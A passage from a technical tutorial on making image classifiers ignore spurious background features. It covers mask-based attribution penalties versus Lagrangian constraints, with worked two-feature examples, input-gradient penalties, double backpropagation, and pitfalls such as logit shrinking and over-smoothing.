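A mask must also match any crop of its image during training. The masks in Salient ImageNet-1M matched only a fixed central crop, so Singla and colleagues trained without the usual random crops. They suggest computing masks for the whole image and then cropping the image and mask together.

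### Images without a mask

An image without a mask can stay in the training set with $m_i = 0$ everywhere. This removes the penalty or perturbation for that image and leaves only the ERM loss, as it does for images in which the object is not visible.

This has a side effect on the penalty strength. If $S$ is the set of images with masks, the penalty averaged over all $N$ images is

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|m_i\odot a_\theta(x_i)\|^2 = \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|m_i\odot a_\theta(x_i)\|^2.$$

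Providing masks for only 5% of the images therefore weakens the penalty by a factor of 20 unless the developer raises $\lambda$. In the two-pixel model with the 90% reliable object pixel, $\lambda$ had to exceed 0.45 before the model followed the object. With masks on a random 5% of images it has to exceed 9, and with masks on 0.2% it has to exceed 225.

An empty mask can also be correct. In the skin-lesion data, only images of benign lesions with patches have masks, because the other images have no patches to mark. The training objective treats images without patches the same as images whose masks are missing, but a missing mask leaves a shortcut unpenalised.

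### How many masks, and how accurate

In the toy experiment, Ross and colleagues masked the corners to make the network use the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50, or 0.2%, when they included annotated images in every minibatch (the small sample of images used for each training step). About half of random 256-image minibatches would contain none of those 50, so including them every time also made the penalty much stronger on average. The corners are in the same place in every image, which probably helped. An artefact that moves or changes its appearance may need more masks.

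Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of masks available on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM. They compared earlier methods with their own, which penalises the largest gradient near each image. When they removed images and masks together, the version of their method that computes a guaranteed upper bound on the gradient lost less than 10% in worst-group accuracy, while the ordinary gradient penalty performed poorly. When they kept all the Decoy MNIST images and removed only masks, the earlier methods deteriorated quickly, but the upper-bound version was unaffected until no masks were left. They conclude that masks for 20% of the training images can be enough.

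However, in the experiment that removed only masks, Ghitu and colleagues also reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they left weight decay unchanged, the share of masks made almost no difference to any method that used weight decay. The earlier methods may therefore have deteriorated because of weaker weight decay, whereas the upper-bound version had used none on Decoy MNIST. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may be the main control on reliance on spurious features in many earlier methods, or at least essential to them. If so, this experiment is weak evidence of how many masks those methods need.

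They also corrupted the masks by enlarging them, shrinking them, shifting them slightly, or moving them far from the decoy. Enlarging the background mask harmed their method most, because the penalty then covered parts of the object. Shifted and misplaced masks also reduced worst-group accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Shrinking the masks had little effect, which is surprising because even a small unmarked part of a decoy reveals the label. This is possibly because fewer pixels carry a weaker signal, and training tends to favour strong ones.

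Ghitu and colleagues advise developers to prioritise the quality of masks over their number. The corruption results support the view that quality matters, but the test of quantity was confounded, so it does not show that number matters less. The results also suggest that, when a developer is unsure where the object ends, marking too little background is better than marking too much. That advice is less safe for photographs than for decoys, because the unmarked strip around a real object may contain a shortcut, such as the water around a duck.

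## Penalty or constraint: stating the requirement and setting its strength

Once the masks are ready, the developer has to decide how much reliance on the masked region to tolerate and how to enforce that limit during training. With a constraint, the developer specifies the limit directly. With a penalty, the developer adds a term to the training loss that grows with reliance, and the amount that remains depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the accuracy gained by using the region. The two approaches give the same classifiers for simple models but can differ for neural networks.

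### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Write $A(\theta)$ for the average background attribution, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|m_i \odot a_\theta(x_i)\|^2$. The constrained problem is then to minimise $L(\theta)$ subject to $A(\theta) \le \varepsilon$. The usual way to solve it combines the loss and the limit in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(A(\theta) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

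The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The maximum of the Lagrangian over $\lambda$ is $L(\theta)$ for a network within the limit and infinite for a network that exceeds it, because the Lagrangian then grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases. Minimising this maximum over all networks, written $\min_\theta \max_\lambda \mathcal{L}$, is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

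If the developer instead fixes $\lambda$ before training, the term $-\lambda\varepsilon$ is a constant, so training amounts to minimising $L(\theta) + \lambda A(\theta)$, which is the attribution penalty. Most papers on background masks use this form. The 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues has "Constraining" in its subtitle, but its method is a penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ and no stated limit.

### A worked example with two features

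Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is $x_1 = y + n_1$, with noise of variance 1, and the background feature is $x_2 = y + n_2$, with noise of variance 1/4. The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so the background is the cleaner signal. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with squared loss, the risk (the average loss over the whole distribution, not just a training sample) is

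$$R(w_1, w_2) = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}w_2^2.$$

The background attribution is $w_2^2$. For a given $w_2$ the best core weight is $w_1 = (1 - w_2)/2$, which leaves a risk of

$$R(w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} - w_2 + \tfrac{3}{4}w_2^2.$$

ERM minimises this at $w_2 = 2/3$ and $w_1 = 1/6$. Adding the penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ moves the minimum to $w_2 = 2/(3 + 4\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1.75$ gives the weights $(0.4, 0.2)$. The constraint $|w_2| \le 0.2$, equivalent to $\varepsilon = 0.04$, gives the same weights because the risk falls as $w_2$ rises towards 2/3, making 0.2 the best permitted value.

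The table also shows accuracy when the background's sign flips at test time, so that $x_2 = -y + n_2$. The accuracies assume Gaussian noise and take the sign of $f(x)$ as the prediction.

| Training | $(w_1, w_2)$ | Risk | Risk after flip | Accuracy | Accuracy after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.17, 0.67) | 0.167 | 2.39 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| $\lambda = 1.75$, or $\lvert w_2\rvert \le 0.2$ | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.81 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
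| $w_2 = 0$ | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Penalty and constraint agree here because of the shape of the trade-off. The lowest risk attainable under a limit $\varepsilon$ is $\frac12 - \sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac34\varepsilon$, for $\varepsilon$ up to the ERM value of 4/9. Plotted against $\varepsilon$, this frontier is a convex curve: it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Minimising risk plus $\lambda$ times attribution means finding the lowest straight line of slope $-\lambda$ that touches the curve. On a convex curve, every point has such a line. Each positive limit therefore has a matching penalty strength,

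$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}} - \frac{3}{4},$$

and sweeping $\lambda$ traces the same frontier as sweeping $\varepsilon$. The matching $\lambda$ is also the price of tightening the limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, lowering the limit by 0.001 adds about 0.00175 to the risk. As the limit approaches zero, the matching $\lambda$ grows without bound, so no finite penalty removes the background weight entirely.

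### Adjusting λ during training

In practice nobody knows the matching $\lambda$ in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend letting training find it. Their basic algorithm, applied to background attribution, is:

1. Choose a limit $\varepsilon$ and start with $\lambda = 0$.
2. Compute the loss $L$ and the background attribution $A$ on the current minibatch.
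3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (A - \varepsilon)\big)$.
4. Update the network with $\lambda$ held fixed: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta\,(L + \lambda A)$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss, the attribution and $\lambda$ settle.

Step 3 is the dual update. It raises $\lambda$ when the attribution exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero. $\eta_\lambda$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes, and setting $\eta_\lambda = 0$ gives training with a fixed penalty.

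In the two-feature example, suppose $\eta_\lambda = 5$ and the developer fully refits the model after every update. ERM has an attribution of 0.444, so the first update raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 2.02, which lowers $w_2$ to 0.18, slightly below the limit of 0.2. Later updates gradually lower $\lambda$ to 1.75, and $w_2$ settles at 0.2.

Dual updates add little computation. In two timing tests by Ramirez and colleagues, training with them took 5.2% and 1.6% longer than training with a fixed penalty. Neither test involved input gradients, but the update is only a little arithmetic on a number that would have to be computed for a penalty anyway.

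### Why a neural network can be different

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, and the frontier may not be convex either. Suppose, as a made-up example, that training can produce only three networks:

| Network | Loss | Background attribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.40 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.5, the constrained solution is Q, but no fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ selects Q. The penalised totals for P, Q and R are $0.10 + \lambda$, $0.35 + 0.4\lambda$ and $0.40$, so P has the lowest total when $\lambda$ is below 0.3 and R has the lowest when it is above 0.3. A sweep over $\lambda$ would therefore jump from P, which relies heavily on the background, to R, which does not rely on it.

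The dual update also fails here, because it oscillates. It raises $\lambda$ while training produces P, until $\lambda$ passes 0.3 and training produces R. R is below the limit, so $\lambda$ then falls until training produces P again. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) warns of this oscillation in non-convex problems.

This happens because the dual method solves $\max_\lambda \min_\theta \mathcal{L}$, which reverses the order of the maximum and minimum in the constrained problem. The dual value cannot exceed the constrained minimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap. For the three networks, the dual value is 0.25 (at $\lambda = 0.3$) and the constrained minimum is 0.35, so the gap is 0.10. In the two-feature example, the gap is zero.

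Cotter and colleagues close the gap with a classifier that picks one of several models at random for each input. With a single constraint, it needs at most two models. Using P and R half the time each gives an average loss of 0.25 and an average attribution of 0.5, which meets the limit. This suits their applications, such as equalising the rates at which a classifier accepts men and women. It is a poor solution for backgrounds, because half of the predictions would come from the network that relies on the background most.

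A better remedy in this case is to penalise only the excess over the limit, as in the objective $L + c\,\max(0, A - \varepsilon)^2$. The totals for P, Q and R are then $0.10 + 0.25c$, $0.35$ and $0.40$, so any $c$ above 1 selects Q. The augmented Lagrangian method combines such a quadratic penalty with a multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues tested an equivalent method, which damps the dual update, on a one-variable problem where every fixed penalty leads to one end of the permitted range or the other. Damped updates found the solution at all eight limits tested, whereas undamped updates did not converge to it. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that exact solutions of the augmented problem are close to optimal and nearly satisfy the limits on new data, but gradient descent on a large network may not find an exact solution.

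How large the gap is for real networks depends partly on how flexible they are. Consider a function whose output is the average of the outputs of P and R. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy is, its loss is at most 0.25. If the attribution is the squared input gradient of the outputs, its attribution is at most 0.5. A network that could represent this function would meet the limit with a lower loss than Q. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, turn this idea into a bound. With high probability, the constrained minimum $P^\star$ and the dual value $\hat D^\star$ computed from training data satisfy

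$$|P^\star - \hat D^\star| \le (1 + \Delta)(M\nu + \bar\zeta).$$

Here $\nu$ measures how poorly the networks can approximate averages of one another, $\bar\zeta$ is the error from using a finite sample, $M$ caps how fast the losses change with the outputs, and $\Delta$ is the size of the multipliers, which grows as the limits tighten. The bound also requires that some network satisfies the limits by a margin.

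This theorem does not directly cover a limit on input gradients. Its constraints depend on the network's outputs, and two networks can have nearly identical outputs on every image in a dataset but very different gradients. The theorem does cover a limit on the loss when the background changes, because the developer can treat the altered images as a second data distribution with its own limit. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) gives a similar formulation that limits how much a transformation of the input may change the predicted probabilities. If the transformation replaces the background, this formulation limits reliance on the background without using attributions.

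### One limit for the average, or one for every image

A limit on average attribution allows low values on some images to offset high values on others. If the background attribution is 0 on 95% of images and 0.8 on the rest, the average is 0.04, which satisfies the limit in the two-feature example. In the skin-lesion data of Nauta and colleagues, 8,973 of 21,804 images have a patch to mask. The others contribute zero, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the average over all images permits an average of about $2.4\varepsilon$ on the images with patches. Averaging over the masked images alone fixes this dilution, but attribution can still differ widely among those images.

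The stricter alternative is a separate limit for every image, $\|m_i \odot a_\theta(x_i)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$. Chamon and Ribeiro analyse both kinds of requirement. An average limit has one multiplier, while limits on individual images need one each:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N) = L(\theta) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i\Big(\|m_i \odot a_\theta(x_i)\|^2 - \varepsilon\Big).$$

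Each $\lambda_i$ has its own dual update, so the images that are hardest to bring within the limit get the most weight. This is useful if their backgrounds are unusually predictive. But an image can also be hard to bring within the limit because its mask covers the object by mistake, and its multiplier then keeps penalising the network for relying on the object.

Capping the multipliers reduces this danger. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, show that a cap is equivalent to letting individual examples exceed the limit at a price. With a cap of $\Lambda$, the problem becomes

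$$\min_{\theta,\ u \ge 0}\ L(\theta) + \frac{\Lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m_i \odot a_\theta(x_i)\|^2 \le \varepsilon + u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the excess allowed on image $i$. A charge on the sum of the excesses encourages solutions in which most of them are zero. This suits a dataset with a few bad masks, though Boero and colleagues introduced the cap for another reason, which is to help the constraints hold on new data.

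Dual updates do work for large image models. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali et al., 2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to withstand worst-case perturbations, while requiring its output on each unaltered image to stay close to the original encoder's. A small second network computed a multiplier for each image. This method was more accurate on perturbed images than a fixed penalty, with similar or better accuracy on clean images. However, multipliers that varied by image also worked much better than a single multiplier, so the advantage over the fixed penalty may come largely from weighting images differently.

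Their limit applies to the encoder's output, not to background attribution. Ross et al., Singla et al., Heo et al. and Zhang et al. do use background masks, but they penalise or perturb the masked region without stating a limit on attribution. None of these papers therefore tests a dual method for background attribution, and the case for using one rests on results from other problems.

### The case for constraints and the reply

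Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties mainly because each limit can be understood on its own. Requiring a classifier to find 80% of the positive cases in one country means the same thing however many other requirements there are, whereas the effect of a penalty weight depends on the loss and on all the other penalties. A developer with separate masks for calibration patches, rulers and hospital tokens could set three limits independently, but would have to tune three penalty weights together.

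Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a constraint makes developers more accountable, because raising a published $\varepsilon$ visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering $\lambda$ to gain accuracy relaxes it in a way that looks like ordinary tuning. Chamon and colleagues point out that the classical statistical guarantees for penalised training cover the sum of the loss and the penalty, so they do not ensure that the attribution on new images will be as low as it was in training.

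The experimental evidence that constraints are easier to tune is limited. In one test, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried the same 20 values as penalty strengths and as dual step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to 70%, with 84% accuracy. None of the penalty strengths did, and the closest gave an average of 75%, with 74% accuracy. But neighbouring values differed by a factor of about two, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty.

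In another test, they needed seven training runs to find a penalty that left about half of a small network's weights active. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven, so missing the target would have barely affected it. These tests show that tuning a penalty takes repeated runs, but they don't measure how much a badly tuned penalty harms an image classifier.

Defenders of penalties can reply with Ross and colleagues' objection that masks are too imprecise for a hard limit. In the two-feature example, suppose the mask mistakenly assigns 0.3 to the core feature, so the measured attribution is $w_2^2 + 0.09w_1^2$. A limit of zero then forces both weights to zero, which makes the classifier useless and raises the risk to 1. The penalty with $\lambda = 1.75$ gives weights of $(0.37, 0.21)$ and a risk of 0.32, almost the same as with a correct mask. A limit of 0.04 also works, giving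 weights of $(0.37, 0.17)$ and a risk of 0.36. In this example, the objection rules out a limit of zero but not a looser one.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows what value of attribution is acceptable. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may be better for soft preferences and for proxy quantities without a clear threshold. Background attribution is such a proxy, since the developer cares about whether predictions stay the same when the background changes. Its scale is also arbitrary, because halving all of a network's outputs leaves every predicted class unchanged but reduces their squared gradient to a quarter of its value.

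Instead, the developer could limit the background's share of total attribution, which does not depend on the scale. In the two-feature example, this share is 94% for ERM and 20% for the weights $(0.4, 0.2)$. Or the developer could require certain behaviour, such as at least 90% accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Cotter and colleagues handle such cases by using a smooth approximation to update the model and the true value to update the multiplier.

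A fixed penalty on background attribution is a reasonable way to explore how far a network can reduce its reliance on backgrounds and how much performance it loses as a result. If the classifier must meet a requirement before anyone uses it, a constraint is the better choice, preferably one on its behaviour when backgrounds change.

### Choosing λ

Ordinary validation accuracy can favour the wrong $\lambda$, so Ross and colleagues suggest increasing $\lambda$ until the ordinary loss and the penalty term are roughly equal. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. For most of their datasets this meant $\lambda = 1{,}000$. When $\lambda$ was much too large, the ordinary loss became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

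This rule is best treated as a starting point. In the two-feature example, matching the two terms at the ERM solution requires $0.444\lambda = 0.167$, or $\lambda = 0.375$. This value reduces $w_2$ only from 0.67 to 0.44, and the risk after a flip is still 1.49. Matching the terms at the start of training would instead give a $\lambda$ that depends on the random initial weights.

A sweep is more informative. Its values should increase by a constant factor, because the useful range can span several orders of magnitude. In the example, $\lambda = 0.1$, 1, 10 and 100 give background weights of 0.59, 0.29, 0.05 and 0.005. For each run, the developer should record the clean loss, the background attribution and the accuracy on images with altered backgrounds. If two neighbouring values of $\lambda$ give very different networks, as with P and R, values in between may not help, and a penalty on the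 excess over a limit is worth trying.

### Choosing ε, and limits that training cannot meet

In practice, a developer can set $\varepsilon$ by measuring the background attribution of an ERM network and choosing a fraction of it. The limit of 0.04 in the example is 9% of the ERM value. The developer can then train networks with a few different limits and keep the loosest limit whose network passes a background-replacement test on held-out images.

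Knowing where the classifier will be used also helps. Suppose a share $q$ of the images in use have a flipped background. Among the three solutions in the table, ERM has the lowest average risk when $q$ is below about 9%, the limit of 0.2 is best between 9% and 35%, and removing the background weight is best above that. A developer who knows how much clean loss is acceptable, but not how much attribution, can instead minimise $A(\theta)$ subject to $L(\theta) \le c$. Khodabandeh and colleagues set up their problem this way, with robustness as the objective and fidelity on clean images as the constraint.

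As Ramirez and colleagues note, a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps growing often means that training cannot meet the limit. With background attribution, an overly strict limit may instead show up as a collapse in accuracy, because a network that gives the same output for every image has zero input gradients and satisfies any limit. A limit of exactly zero can also make $\lambda$ grow forever even when a useful solution exists. In the two-feature example, $w_2 = 0$ satisfies this limit, but every finite $\lambda$ leaves some background weight, so each update raises $\lambda$ again.

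When the multiplier keeps growing or accuracy collapses, the developer should first check the masks, starting with the images that have the largest attributions or multipliers. If the masks are correct, the developer can loosen $\varepsilon$, cap the multiplier, or accept that the background carries information the object does not. If the multiplier swings up and down instead of growing, the cause may be noisy minibatch estimates of the attribution, especially when few images in each batch have masks. A smaller dual step or a running average may steady it. If neither works, damping is the next thing to try.

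A classifier that meets the limit on the training images may still exceed it on new ones. The developer should therefore measure attribution on held-out images that have masks, and may need to train with a slightly stricter limit than the required one.

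## Penalising input gradients on the background

A penalty or constraint on attribution requires a way to measure it. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient, and several later methods keep the structure of the Ross loss but use a different measure.

### The three-term loss

Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ for image $i$. Let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ run over the pixels. Ross and colleagues minimise

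$$\underbrace{-\sum_{i}\sum_{k} y_{ik}\log p_{ik}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{d}\Big(m_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{id}}\sum_{k}\log p_{ik}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2}_{\text{regular}}.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss and the last is weight decay. The middle term is the attribution penalty, where the attribution is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the classes.

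If the mask covers the whole image, the penalty makes the network less sensitive to every pixel. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that such a penalty can improve accuracy on new data, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used one to make networks less vulnerable to small adversarial changes. A mask over only part of the image discourages particular rules, such as "grass means cow". *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) applies the idea to synthetic images, where the object's location is known from how the image was made.

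The loss could also have rewarded large gradients on the object. Ross and colleagues decided against this because when a network classifies an image with high confidence, a small change in the object should barely affect its output, so small gradients there are often correct. The right size for these gradients is also not known in advance. But without such a reward, the penalty is equally low for a network that is insensitive only to the background and for one that has become insensitive to the whole image.

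### One training step

The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, and training needs the derivative of that penalty with respect to the parameters. This requires two backward passes, a procedure known as double backpropagation:

1. Run a minibatch through the network and compute the class probabilities and the cross-entropy loss.
2. Run a backward pass from the summed log-probabilities to the pixels, and keep a record of every operation in it. The result is the input gradient $g$, with one value for each pixel and colour channel.
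3. Multiply $g$ by the mask, square the values, add them up and multiply by $\lambda$.
4. Add the cross-entropy loss and weight decay, then run a second backward pass from this total to the parameters.
5. Update the parameters.

The second pass involves second derivatives, but the software never builds the huge matrix of all of them. The software treats the recorded first pass as one more computation and differentiates the single number it produces (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

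A network with one hidden unit shows what the update does. Let its score be $s = v\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$, where $\mathrm{relu}$ returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As before, $x_1$ is the object and $x_2$ the background. For simplicity, the penalty here acts on the gradient of the score itself. When the unit is active, $\partial s/\partial x_2 = vw_2$, so the penalty is $\lambda v^2w_2^2$. Its derivative is $2\lambda v^2w_2$ with respect to $w_2$, $2\lambda vw_2^2$ with respect to $v$, and zero with respect to $w_1$ and $b$. The update therefore shrinks the background weight $w_2$, but it also shrinks $v$, which scales the object's contribution to the score. When the unit is inactive, the penalty is zero and changes no parameters.

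Fel and colleagues show that in deeper networks of this type, too, penalising the gradient of a raw score changes the weights but not the biases, which help determine where each unit switches on.

The extra pass slows training, and storing the record from step 2 uses memory. On the skin-lesion data, Heo and colleagues found that training with the penalty took 2.3 times as long as ERM.

### The original experiments

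Ross and colleagues trained a small network, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, that reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits. In Decoy MNIST, the grey square was 4 × 4 pixels, and its shade in the training images was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. Penalising input gradients in the squares returned test accuracy to the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

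This is good evidence that the penalty changed the network's behaviour, because the test altered the decoy itself. It was also an easy case, because the masks were exact and the square covered only 2% of the image.

A second experiment used tabular data instead of images. Each row combined measurements from a breast tumour with measurements from an iris flower, and both predicted the label. Removing the iris measurements at test time lowered the accuracy of ERM from 92% to 81%. A network with a penalty on those measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

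Ross and colleagues used toy colour images that obey both a corner rule and a top-row rule to test whether a mask can make a network switch rules. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. That rule may be easier, since the four corners can share a colour in only 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 24. With a penalty on the corner gradients, the network switched to the top-row rule. The researchers tracked the switch by counting the pixels whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest in the image, almost all of which were in the corners or the top row. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules.

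The evidence for this switch is weaker than for Decoy MNIST. Both rules classify every test image correctly, so accuracy cannot show which one the network uses, and the gradients that revealed the switch are what the penalty reduced. Test images that satisfied only one of the rules would have shown which rule the network used.

Ross and colleagues also tried the penalty without human-made masks. They trained a network, masked the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained a second network with that mask, and repeated the process. The aim is to give an expert several accurate networks that rely on different features. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy on ordinary digits, although later networks sometimes began to use the decoys again.

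The procedure can fail if the first network uses every predictive feature. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example with two features, each of which separates the classes perfectly on its own. The first network learns a diagonal boundary that depends on both, so the mask covers both after the first round and leaves no alternative to find.

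On Heo and colleagues' harder version of Decoy MNIST, the penalty raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was 46.2%. This improvement fell far short of the full recovery in the original experiment.

### Which quantity to differentiate

"The input gradient" can mean the gradient of the loss, a probability, a log-probability or a logit (a class's raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities). The choice determines which images the penalty affects.

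With two classes, the true class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its logit minus the other class's logit. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to a background pixel is $-(1-p)z'$, where $z'$ is the derivative of $z$ with respect to that pixel. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives the version for any number of classes, in which the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label.

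For the summed log-probabilities, the two classes contribute

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-p)z' - pz' = (1-2p)z'.$$

| Quantity differentiated | Gradient | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $-(1-p)z'$ | $-0.5z'$ | $-0.01z'$ |
| Summed log-probabilities | $(1-2p)z'$ | $0$ | $-0.98z'$ |
| Probability of the true class | $p(1-p)z'$ | $0.25z'$ | $0.0099z'$ |
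| Logit difference | $z'$ | $z'$ | $z'$ |

The penalty squares these values, so for the same dependence on the background, a penalty on the loss gradient is 2,500 times weaker at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. This is a serious problem because a network soon fits images with highly predictive backgrounds confidently.

In the extreme case, the two-pixel model with squared error, the weights $(0, 1)$ use only the background and fit every training image exactly. Because $f = y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the background pixel, $2(f-y)w_2$, is zero, and so is the penalty. Fel and colleagues prove that, for linear models, most attribution penalties select the same solutions if some solution with minimal loss ignores the unwanted feature. They note that the loss-gradient penalty is an exception because it vanishes at every exact fit. They attribute that penalty to Ross and colleagues,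 but the loss in the 2017 paper uses summed log-probabilities, which keep nearly their full gradient on confident images.

Summed log-probabilities have the opposite weakness, because their gradient vanishes at the decision boundary, where a small change in the background is most likely to change the predicted label. This matters more for difficult images and early in training, when the probabilities are still close to equal, than when the network fits nearly all its training images with confidence, as it did on Decoy MNIST.

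Ross and colleagues found that penalising the gradients of log-probabilities worked better than penalising those of probabilities. Summing over the classes gave comparable but slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. They did not report testing the logit difference, which avoids both weaknesses in the two-class case.

With more classes, another option is to differentiate only the logit of the correct class. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, object that irrelevant features can then still influence the logits of the other classes. They differentiate $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ instead, which depends on all the logits. This is closely related to the choice of Ross and colleagues, because for $K$ classes

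$$\sum_k \log p_k = \sum_k z_k - K\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

If the logits always sum to a constant, the two gradients differ only by a factor of $-K$.

Yang and colleagues compared two input-gradient penalties, a single-logit penalty and their own, on images of digits with an uninformative pattern above or below the digit. They used no masks, so both penalties covered the whole image. Attribution on the pattern, measured with integrated gradients, was 3.66 after ordinary training, 3.46 with the single-logit penalty and 2.26 with theirs. Accuracy fell from 99.1% with ordinary training to 94.6% with the single-logit penalty and 93.1% with theirs.

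On Waterbirds, neither penalty clearly improved on the 62.9% worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. The single-logit penalty gave 58.2%, and the proposed penalty gave 63.8% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Without a mask, a gradient penalty cannot distinguish background pixels from foreground pixels.

### Shrinking the logits

A network can lower most of these penalties by scaling down all its logits, which shrinks the gradients without changing the predicted labels or reducing the network's reliance on the background. In the two-pixel model, halving the output changes the weights from $(0.2, 0.4)$ to $(0.1, 0.2)$ and cuts the penalty to a quarter. The background still has twice the weight of the object, and reversing the background still makes every prediction wrong.

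Shrinking the logits also reduces a penalty on the input gradient of summed log-probabilities. For an image with $p = 0.99$, halving the logits reduces $p$ to 0.91 and the penalty to about 17% of its previous value. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the total loss can easily fall if $\lambda$ is large. A penalty on the loss gradient falls when the logits grow instead. Doubling them at $p = 0.99$ reduces this penalty by a factor of about 2,400, because $1 - p$ shrinks much faster than $z'$ grows.

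The cross-entropy loss limits how far training shrinks the network's response to its input, since the loss rises as the network becomes less certain. But if the object is hard to recognise, shrinking the response to the whole image may be easier than learning new features. The network then becomes less sensitive to the background because it has become less sensitive in general, which is called over-smoothing.

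Heo and colleagues found signs of this on their version of Decoy MNIST. They measured the size of the gradient on the decoy half of each training image, and its ratio to the gradient on the digit half. With the gradient penalty, the median decoy gradient was 0.0023, almost 3,000 times smaller than the 6.7 in a network they trained to withstand bounded changes to the decoy. But the median ratio was 0.26 with the penalty, about five times larger than the other network's 0.05.

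Results on their six-class subset of Salient ImageNet also fit this explanation. The gradient penalty raised RCS from 0.479 to 0.525, meaning the network became relatively more dependent on the object. However, clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%, and accuracy with noise on the irrelevant regions fell from 87.5% to 82.2%. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only about 150 test images.

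A developer can detect over-smoothing by recording both the object and background gradients. If the two fall by the same factor, the penalty has only scaled the gradients down.

### Flat at the training images, steep between them

Heo and colleagues' main criticism would apply even without over-smoothing. The penalty acts on the gradient at the training images, and a zero gradient there does not prevent the output from changing for other inputs.

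A small network proves the point. Suppose the background pixel $x_2$ equals the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and consider

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}\big(x_2 + \tfrac12\big) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}\big(x_2 - \tfrac12\big) - 1.$$

This function is $-1$ for every $x_2$ below $-\tfrac12$ and $+1$ for every $x_2$ above $\tfrac12$, with a steep slope in between. It classifies every training image correctly from the background alone, but its gradient at every training image is zero. The penalty is therefore zero for any $\lambda$ and any quantity in the table.

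Whether weight decay excludes such a network depends on the strength of the object signal. The squared weights of this network, ignoring biases, sum to at least 8 however they are divided between the layers. If the object pixel $x_1$ also equals $y$, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + 1) - 1$ produces the same output from the object with a total of 2, so weight decay favours the object. If the object signal is five times weaker, so that $x_1 = 0.2y$, the equivalent network is $5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + 0.2) - 1$, with a minimum total of 10, so weight decay favours the network that uses the background.

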